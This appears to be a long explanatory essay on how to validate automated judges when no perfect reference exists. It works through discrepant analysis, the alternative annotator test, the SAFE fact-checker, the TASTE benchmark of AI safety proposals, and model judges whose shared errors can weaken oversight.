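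This is good evidence that the probabilities contain medical information that a single stage per epoch can hide, but weaker evidence that the network chose the right stage. The researchers trained a second program to recognise which patterns of probabilities occur in narcolepsy, and that program could use the network's consistent mistakes. If the network often confused N1 with REM sleep in people with narcolepsy but not in others, the confusion would help with the diagnosis.

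In prostate cancer, researchers have made the comparison that is missing for arousals by checking a program's grades and pathologists' grades against the same later deaths. Pathologists grade the cancer by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope, and they often disagree. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,517 men who had had their prostates removed and whose original pathology reports gave a grade. It measured how often the man with the worse grade in a pair died of the cancer sooner, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.85 when it sorted the men into groups like the pathologists' grades, and the pathologists scored 0.79. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.00 to 0.14, so the program's lead was only just statistically significant.

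This is stronger evidence than agreement with a panel, because copying the pathologists' mistakes would not help a program here. But deaths may not be an entirely fair test of the pathologists. Doctors may have given more treatment to men with worse grades in their reports, and successful treatment would make those grades look less predictive, as the preventive drug could have done for the skin test. The researchers also designed their system to predict deaths, while a pathologist's task is to apply the grading rules, so the program may be better at judging risk without being better at grading.

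### The right total from the wrong marks

Like the ICC for the arousal index, a comparison with an outcome such as sleepiness tests the detector's total for a night, not its individual marks. If the detector made every mark one minute late, the association with sleepiness would be almost the same.

Even the total number of arousals could be wrong. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues measured the effect of doubling the arousal count, which means they analysed its logarithm. If a second detector marked exactly twice as many arousals as the first every night, its logarithms would all be higher by the same amount, and its association with sleepiness would be identical. The nap tests therefore can't show whether a person has 20 arousals an hour or 40, which matters to a doctor who uses a fixed threshold.

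To test individual marks, researchers need an umpire that occurs at a known time. Glasziou and colleagues allow the umpire to be a cause of the condition as well as a consequence, and noise is one cause of arousals. Researchers could play faint sounds at random times during the night, withholding the times from both the scorers and the detector. They could then take the marks made only by the detector and those made only by the scorers, and compare how often each kind began within a few seconds of a sound with how often it would by chance.

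If many of the detector's extra marks followed the sounds, the scorers would have missed real arousals, which could help explain the 295 places where the 2026 detector marked an arousal and none of the ten scorers did. The test would directly cover only arousals caused by noise. Arousals with no visible trigger, on which scorers agree least, might be harder to detect.

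## A fact-checking program that overruled its human annotators

Outside evidence about whether a sleeper had an arousal is hard to find, but anyone with enough time can look up how many awards a film won. *Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared a fact-checking program with human annotators. It reported that the program was right on about three-quarters of a sample of the facts on which the two disagreed, and called this kind of performance "superhuman". The result is good evidence that the program beat these annotators but, as with medical tests, disagreements alone can't show how often either was right overall.

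### Splitting an answer into facts

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks long answers written by chatbots. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, a language model first splits an answer into individual facts. It then sends queries about each fact to Google Search and works out, in several steps, whether the results support it.

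Errors can occur at either stage. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and found about 13% of them incomplete. Half of the incomplete facts were missing a condition, which can change a claim's meaning, as when "the drug is safe for adults" becomes "the drug is safe". *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes errors at the search stage. SAFE sends five queries per fact but receives only snippets, the short extracts that Google shows with each result. In one case, repetitive and misleading snippets led it to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* received 50 Academy Award nominations.

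SAFE takes its evidence from the web, so it has less opportunity to learn its annotators' habits than a sleep-scoring program trained on scorers' labels. But SAFE and an annotator who skims the same search results may still agree because both accept the same false claim.

### A hundred disagreements

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts, and the two gave the same rating 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was judged right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the crowd workers. VentureBeat does not report who re-judged the 100 cases, or whether they knew which rating was SAFE's. If they knew, they might have favoured one side.

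SAFE was clearly better than these annotators if the judging was fair. If the annotators were right in the other 24 cases, SAFE's accuracy across all the facts was higher than theirs by 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24), or about 15 percentage points. With a sample of only 100, that figure is uncertain by about five points either way, but SAFE would still be ahead.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises the field's claims, objected to the word "superhuman". He suggested on Twitter that it might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared its use to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that SAFE would have to compete with expert fact-checkers, and asked for more detail about the annotators' qualifications, pay and methods. Its article includes no reply from Wei and colleagues.

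Later evidence supports Marcus. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of SAFE on claims from long, AI-written research reports. That version classified 55.9% of the claims correctly, while a checker that called every claim "supported" would have scored about 60%. The evidence for such claims is often spread across whole scientific papers, and snippets rarely show it. SAFE's lead over crowd workers on simpler facts is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on work that needs an expert.

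But experts are not always accurate either. Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check claims from their own specialities, and hid among them 143 claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false. Working alone, the students were right on only 60.8% of these. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 84%. The students' main weakness may have been accepting too many false claims.

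### Counting every agreement as correct

SAFE and the annotators may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer. If every agreement were correct, SAFE would be right on all of the 72% of facts they agreed on and on 76% of the remaining 28%, which makes 93% overall. Statisticians who study medical tests call this kind of calculation discrepant analysis, in which a third test settles the disagreements between a new test and an old one, and every agreement counts as correct.

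Suppose a program and an annotator each rate 1,000 claims as true or false, and each is right on 800. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 40 claims (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000), both are right on 640, and each alone is right on 160. A perfect judge who settles the 320 disagreements will side with the program on 160 of them. Counting the 680 agreements as correct brings the program's score to 840, or 84%.

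Now suppose they share more errors and are both wrong on 120 claims. They disagree on only 160, and the program wins 80 of those. With the 840 agreements, it gets credit for 920 claims, or 92%. In general,

credited accuracy = true accuracy + share of claims that both get wrong

| Claims that both get wrong | Agreement between program and annotator | Credited accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
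| 40 | 68% | 84% | 80% |
| 120 | 84% | 92% | 80% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The annotator receives the same undeserved credit, so the more errors the two share, the better both look.

In this example, even a judge who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would side with the program about half the time, giving it about the same 84% or 92%. In its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the FDA tells developers not to use results revised by re-judging only the disagreements. This kind of re-judging can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, so the new test's score can only rise.

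The FDA's example has 220 patients. The new test and the old one agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on seven of those. They disagree on the other nine, and the new test is right on eight. Under discrepant analysis, the new test appears correct for 219 patients (99.5%), when it is correct for 212 (96.4%). The distortion is much larger for sick patients, because both tests missed the same six of them. The new test appears to find 45 of 46 sick patients (98%), but actually finds 44 of 51 (86%).

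Hawkins and colleagues point out that discrepant analysis is not always worse than treating the old labels as correct. In the first row of the table, the program's agreement with the annotator understates its accuracy by 12 percentage points, while discrepant analysis overstates it by four. In the second row, agreement overstates its accuracy by four points and discrepant analysis by 12. Researchers can't tell how large the error is from the agreement rate and the discrepant-analysis score alone. A program and an annotator who were each right 91% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 84% of claims, and the program would receive credit for 92%, the same figures as in the second row.

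According to the FDA, judging only the cases where two tests disagree, even accurately, can't show how much more often one test is right than the other. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, the annotators were wrong on 21% of facts and SAFE on 7%, so the annotators made about three times as many mistakes. If a quarter of the agreements were wrong, the figures would be 39% and 25%, and the annotators would have made about 1.6 times as many. SAFE's lead is about 15 percentage points in both cases.

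### When expert and program were both wrong

The hidden claims in the study by Huang and colleagues make it possible to count shared errors directly. After the students had checked the claims alone, they saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons and could change their answers. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the students' first answers:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
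| Student right | 64 | 23 |
| Student wrong | 40 | 16 |

Discrepant analysis would count the agent as right on 120 of the 143 claims (84%), although it was right on only 104 (73%). The students and the agent agreed on 80 claims and were wrong on 16 of them, even though they had no special tendency to make the same mistakes. Independent errors would have produced about 15 shared mistakes.

Seeing the agent's reasons helped the students correct 32 of the 40 claims on which only the agent had been right. They corrected none of the 16 on which both they and the agent had been wrong. Huang and colleagues propose maintaining benchmarks in a similar way. When a program disagrees with a benchmark's label, it submits evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label before anyone scores the program. Agreement never triggers an audit, so an error shared by the program and the label stays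 in the benchmark.

A stronger program can later expose such an error by giving a different verdict. The students did two more audits with better agents, and their accuracy rose from 80.4% after the first audit to 90.9% after the third. To reach 90.9%, they must have corrected at least three of the 16 shared errors. The others could have remained after all three audits.

Huang and colleagues then tested their own program on three older fact-checking benchmarks and re-examined only its disagreements with the labels. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one benchmark, SciFact, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on another. In a blind review of 30 disagreements on the third, experts agreed with the program in 28. This is strong evidence that many of the program's apparent errors came from errors or ambiguities in the labels. But the revised accuracies are too high if any of the agreements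 were wrong. If 5% of the program's agreements with SciFact's labels were wrong, its accuracy there would be about 90%.

Other researchers have audited labels in the same one-sided way. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for errors in fact-checking benchmarks only among examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label. The researchers explain that inspecting every example by hand was impractical. That is a good reason not to check every example where the models all agreed with the label, but they could have checked a random sample of them.

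*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 disagreements between models and annotators and found that many were the annotators' mistakes. It acknowledges that annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them, which would count against the models. It speculates that such cases are very rare, because claims on which everyone agrees are probably easier. Those claims probably are easier on average, but a fifth of the agreements on Huang and colleagues' hidden claims were wrong.

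Discrepant analysis is also still used in medical AI. *Detection of protozoan and helminth parasites in concentrated wet mounts of stool*, from 2025, reports that a detector found 472 of the 477 parasites (98.9%) in a set of samples. The original labels contained only 265, and the researchers confirmed the rest after the detector had flagged unexpected organisms. The detector clearly found many parasites that people had overlooked, but any that both had missed would be absent from the 477, which would make the 98.9% too high.

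### Checking agreements blind

The remedy is to re-judge a random sample of the agreements too, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend for medical tests. In the example with 120 shared errors, a judge who checked 100 of the 840 agreements would find about 14 wrong. That scales to about 118 of the 840, which lowers the program's estimated accuracy from 92% to about 80%, give or take six percentage points. For SAFE, re-judging 200 agreements would probably have been enough to estimate its accuracy to within about five points.

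In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on how to evaluate medical tests without a complete and perfect reference. They advise against ordinary discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the disagreements, and say that researchers still need to establish whether also rechecking a sample of the agreements removes enough of the bias. That depends mainly on having judges who do not share the errors they are checking for.

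Judges also shouldn't know which answer came from the program, or whether the program and the annotator agreed, because a judge who sees two matching answers may accept them without checking. Researchers can mix agreements and disagreements together and hide both answers until the judge has decided. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second annotators whose expertise didn't quite match the topic often deferred to the first, which could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

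Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, did check agreements blind. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software flaw. Ding and Wu had a language model label every task twice, in separate rounds, for whether its description and software versions matched the flaw it was supposed to test. The two labels matched on 1,400 tasks and differed on 107.

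Experts settled the 107 disagreements. Ding and Wu point out that two rounds with the same model and instructions can make the same mistake, so they also had reviewers check 90 of the 1,400 agreements blind. The reviewers changed two labels. After adjusting for how they had chosen the 90, Ding and Wu estimate that 0.85% of the agreements were wrong, or about 12 tasks. The estimate is rough because it rests on two errors, and the labels came from a language model rather than from people. But unlike the other audits, this one gave a reason to trust the agreements. The estimated error rate here is under 1%, compared with 20% on Huang and colleagues' hidden claims, so researchers can't safely assume an error rate for a new set of labels.

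In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two additional annotators relabelled 50 claims from a new benchmark, and their labels matched the original ones on 94%. However, the researchers gave them the passage that the original annotators had used as evidence for each claim. If the original annotators had overlooked a page that contradicted a claim, the new ones would not have seen it either. The exercise therefore tested whether people interpret the same passage in the same way. To check whether it was the right passage, the new annotators would have had to search for evidence themselves.

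## Language models as judges where expert opinion is the only reference

Nobody can look up whether a summary reads well or a research plan is worth pursuing. Researchers now often use language models for such judgements. They usually validate these models the way sleep researchers validate scoring software, by comparing a model's answers with those of several people. A statistical test published in 2025 provides a rule, based on this comparison, for when a model may replace an annotator. A 2026 benchmark called TASTE uses experts' preferences to measure how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.

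### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three annotators label the same items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares, item by item, whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. For categorical labels, closeness is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label.

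They then calculate two figures for each annotator left out:

ρ(model) = share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator

ρ(annotator) = share of items on which the annotator is at least as close as the model

Ties count towards both. The model beats the annotator if ρ(model) is significantly higher than ρ(annotator) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the time and money that a model saves. The test statistic is

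t = (ρ(annotator) − ρ(model) − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The more negative t is, the stronger the evidence for the model. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test needs at least 30 items. The best model for a dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.2, and typically needed 100 to 150 when it was 0.1.

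They tried the test on ten datasets. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are long outdated, but the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about food, service and so on | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| How news articles frame climate change | Trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
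| Relations between pairs of words | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

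Two models also passed on summaries once the researchers put four labelled examples in the prompt.

In many datasets, the labellers vary from item to item. For these, *AltRA-Test* (2026) draws several human labels for each item at random and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if agreement among the mixed labels is not meaningfully lower than among the all-human labels. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the setups.

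### Replacing an annotator is easier than surpassing one

A model can pass the alternative annotator test while doing worse than the people it would replace. Suppose it ties with an annotator on 74 of 100 items, is closer to the remaining annotators on 10 and further from them on 16. Then ρ, the share of items on which each ties or is closer, is 0.84 for the model and 0.90 for the annotator. With the test's margin ε at 0.2, t is −2.75 (p is about 0.004), so the model wins the comparison even though the annotator was closer more often. With ε at 0.1, the result is not significant.

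The published passes depended heavily on this allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four of the models, all four failed on every dataset except the star ratings once ε was below 0.05. A pass therefore supports the claim that a model is good enough to use instead of hiring another annotator, given what it saves, but not the claim that the model is better.

For that stronger claim, Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero and score both the model and the people against correct answers, such as exam solutions. They also count how many people the model beats. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model is above the human average of 60 but beats only one person.

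Setting ε to zero is not enough when there are no correct answers to compare against. In the earlier example of 1,000 events, each scorer gives the prevailing answer 80% of the time, and a shared habit makes that answer wrong on 200 events. With three scorers, a detector that always gives the prevailing answer is closer to the other two scorers than the left-out scorer is on about 128 events and further away on about eight, so it beats all three. A detector that is always correct is closer on about 109 events and further away on about 109, so it would normally beat none of them.

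Calderon and colleagues explain this with a proof that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority vote gets the highest possible score. Their simulations show that the test detects a model more accurate than the annotators, but the simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, so the simulations don't cover habits that annotators share.

### How the measure decides which judge wins

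On the summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest average ρ(model) of the six models, 0.62, but the lowest correlation with the experts' ratings, 0.12. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, but a ρ(model) of only 0.48. The choice of judge would therefore depend on the measure used.

Much of the difference came from one part of the task, rating whether a summary was consistent with the article. The experts' majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of summaries. Mistral's scores were similarly lopsided, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass their test, much as a detector that marks no arousals can pass Xu and colleagues' test. They suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

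Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study another reason that validation can lead to choosing the wrong judge. Raters usually have to choose one label even when they find two acceptable, and people and models may choose between them differently.

Suppose raters must call each of 100 chatbot replies polite or rude. Sixty are clear. Either label is defensible for the other 40, but most raters call each of them polite. Judge A also calls all 40 polite, but mislabels ten of the clear replies. Judge B labels every clear reply correctly and calls the other 40 rude. Judge A agrees with the majority on 90% of replies and judge B on only 60%, even though all of judge B's labels are defensible.

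Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every label they find acceptable. A hypnodensity records how many scorers chose each stage, but not whether any of them would have accepted another. Across 11 rating tasks, the usual method sometimes selected a judge that performed roughly 30% worse than the one selected by Guerdan and colleagues' method.

### Ninety-two pairs of AI safety proposals

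AI safety research often concerns systems that don't exist yet, so researchers can't judge a proposal by waiting for its results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two such proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

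Working alone, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion within pairs, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences held with strong confidence. The researchers being compared had not talked to each other, so the increase can't be explained by one persuading the other. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not produce the same increase.

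Raters often disagree in this kind of work. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students compared a model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers. They were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of the pairs. If each had chosen win, tie or loss at random, they would have been unanimous on about 11%. The model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10, but with so little agreement this is weak evidence that its proposals were as good as those derived from the papers.

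To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59%, and the lowest score was 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate 77% for experienced human researchers.

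### Where the human figure of 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues checked each label against scores from the two researchers who had rated the same proposal but had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same research question, so one researcher could have rated both, but in the other 74, often nobody had. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal, possibly from different people, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. After they excluded seven ties, the scores agreed with the label 77% of the time on the remaining 85 pairs.

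This method probably underestimates agreement slightly, because one researcher's 3 may be another's 4. But other choices could have raised the measured agreement. The creators justified their filters for confidence and score gap by showing that the filters increased agreement in the same data. The figure also depends on which pairs they removed to limit repetition. When they removed pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

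Four proposals each appear in ten pairs. Without those proposals, 52 pairs remain, on which human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to eight, which could easily be due to chance with so few pairs.

The 77% also measures agreement, not accuracy. If the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 87% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 is about 0.77). A flawless judge would then match the labels on 87% of pairs.

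### What a low score can mean

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence that any of the models can do the task. The repeated proposals increase the role of luck further. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, which would be slightly odd if it were only guessing.

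A model that could not distinguish good proposals from bad ones would score about 50%. A score reliably below that would suggest that the model detects something the researchers also respond to, but ranks it the opposite way.

The design can't rule out that a low-scoring model has better judgement than the researchers, but the researchers would have to share many mistakes for this to be true. For a flawless judge to score 60%, the labels would have to be wrong on 40% of pairs. If the other researchers were wrong equally often, 77% agreement between two researchers would require both to be wrong on about 28% of pairs, compared with 16% if their mistakes were independent. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so they may well share some biases.

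We can check the data for mistakes that only one researcher made. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores differed from the label. If Fable 5 had been correcting individual mistakes, we would expect it to agree with the other researchers on most of these pairs, but it agreed with the label on 56% of them. That gives no sign of better judgement, though 16 pairs are too few to show much.

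Some of the models' errors came from using the wrong criterion. Baig and colleagues instructed the models to judge the proposals' merits, not how well they answered the research question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the scores of five of the strongest models by an average of 17 percentage points. With the question visible, Fable 5 scored 31% on these 18 pairs and 69% on the other 74, so its overall score understates how well it compares proposals written for different questions.

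The order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities, in some cases by as much as 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes a simple preference for whichever proposal comes first, so such a preference can't explain the low scores.

A model can also score higher without judging better. Kimi K3 reached 66% when its prompt included examples of the researchers' earlier ratings. But Baig and colleagues found that models given such examples often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could raise its score a lot by learning that person's habits.

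A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 could not search the web. The benchmark may therefore measure agreement with experts' quick impressions, which might change if they had a day to read the earlier work.

Baig and colleagues chose the proposals in a way that could also have put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote them in groups of four, and a grader based on the same model kept its top-rated proposal from each group. Language models also helped with later rounds of selection. These steps will have removed many of the differences in quality that such models can detect, while leaving those that only people notice. Opus 4.6 itself scored 45%. Testing models on unselected proposals would show how much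 the selection affected their scores.

### Model judges with the same blind spots

When human labels are scarce, researchers can use models to judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy.

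The simplest form of the similarity measure has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates the expected agreement from the two models' accuracies.

Suppose a judge and two other models, A and B, each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them will both be right on about 49 questions and choose the same wrong option on about three, so they will agree on about 52. Model B agrees with the judge on 52, so their similarity is 0. Model A agrees with the judge on 85, including 20 on which both choose the same wrong option, so their similarity is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. If the judge marks answers correct when they match its own, model A scores 85% and model B scores 52%, although they are equally accurate.

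Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A vote among several of the best models may therefore remove less error than it would if their mistakes were independent. Researchers could choose judges that make different mistakes, but they need questions with known answers to identify those judges.

### A judge no better than the model it grades

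Researchers can also combine a model judge with a small number of true labels. The judge grades thousands of answers, people grade a few hundred of the same ones, and researchers use the difference on those few hundred to correct the judge's average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

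A case with yes-or-no verdicts shows why. If the judge can grade unlimited answers for free, then

labels needed with the judge = labels needed without it × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The best case is that the judge never accepts a wrong answer, so that all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. Then r² is 0.44, and about 560 labels do the work of 1,000. If the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often, r² is only 0.20, and researchers still need about 800.

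This limit applies to the systems people most want to evaluate, because the strongest model available has no stronger model to judge it. For tasks like the one in TASTE, even half the usual number of true labels would be hard to get, since people can supply only opinions.

### Planting errors in the test

Researchers can create some known answers for a task that otherwise has none. For example, they could remove the control group from a sound research proposal and check whether a judge rates the original higher. The correct answer doesn't depend on a vote among experts, although people still choose which flaws to plant. If a judge often misses obvious flaws, researchers have good reason not to trust it, however well it agrees with experts.

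A judge that finds planted flaws may still miss flaws that nobody planted. The best evidence that the skill carries over comes from computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise code, partly using bugs that people had inserted. On code containing mistakes that another model had made itself, people preferred the trained model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, a programmer can usually confirm a reported bug by running the code, and there is no comparable test for whether a research question is unimportant.

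The recorded discussions from TASTE suggest that a judge could find every planted error and still be poor at other parts of research judgement. Planted errors could test for misreading a proposal, which was the main cause of 17% of the researchers' disagreements, and for not knowing about earlier work, which caused another 9%. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty.

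Even within one task, a model that does well on some parts may do poorly on others. Every model Calderon and colleagues tested on the skin lesions passed on features involving colour, but the models struggled with shape. Similarly, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' method for recognising trustworthy labels worked less well on a new type of task. Before relying on planted errors, researchers could leave out one type of error at a time and check whether success on the others predicts success on the one left out. This would still not test performance on questions whose answers nobody can verify.

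### Other labels and later outcomes

Another partial check is to score the same answers against labels from different sources. *SoundnessBench* (2026) uses labels derived from reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and labels from experts who read only the proposals. It also scores models separately on the proposals where the two sources agree. If a model's score changes a lot with the source, at least one set of labels is a poor guide, but similar scores don't rule out a shared bias, since both sets come from people in the same field.

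Judged against the experts' labels, Llama 3.3 70B recognised all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so it was approving nearly everything. A single overall score could hide this problem. With a harsher prompt, the model recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones.

Some researchers test models against later events instead of ratings. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models did badly, but the paper cautions that citation speed may be a flawed measure of good research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models identified the tasks and general methods that researchers later used, but rarely the concrete approaches.

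A model could also score badly on this comparison by having good ideas that the field overlooked. *IdeaTaste* therefore had experts review proposals without knowing which came from a model. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked. This evidence is useful, but it is still expert opinion. Publications and citations also depend partly on what experts already believe, so a fashion that misleads a whole field would affect them too.

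A stronger check is to carry out the proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the models' ideas higher from the proposals alone. After seeing the results, they lowered their scores for the models' ideas significantly more than for the experts' ideas, which eliminated the models' lead. The reviewers had therefore tended to overrate the models' ideas, and because they shared this error, agreement among them would not have revealed it.

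One could do the same for pairs on which a model and the TASTE researchers disagree, but each proposal was for a four-month project with two people. Carrying out both proposals in ten pairs would take 160 person-months.
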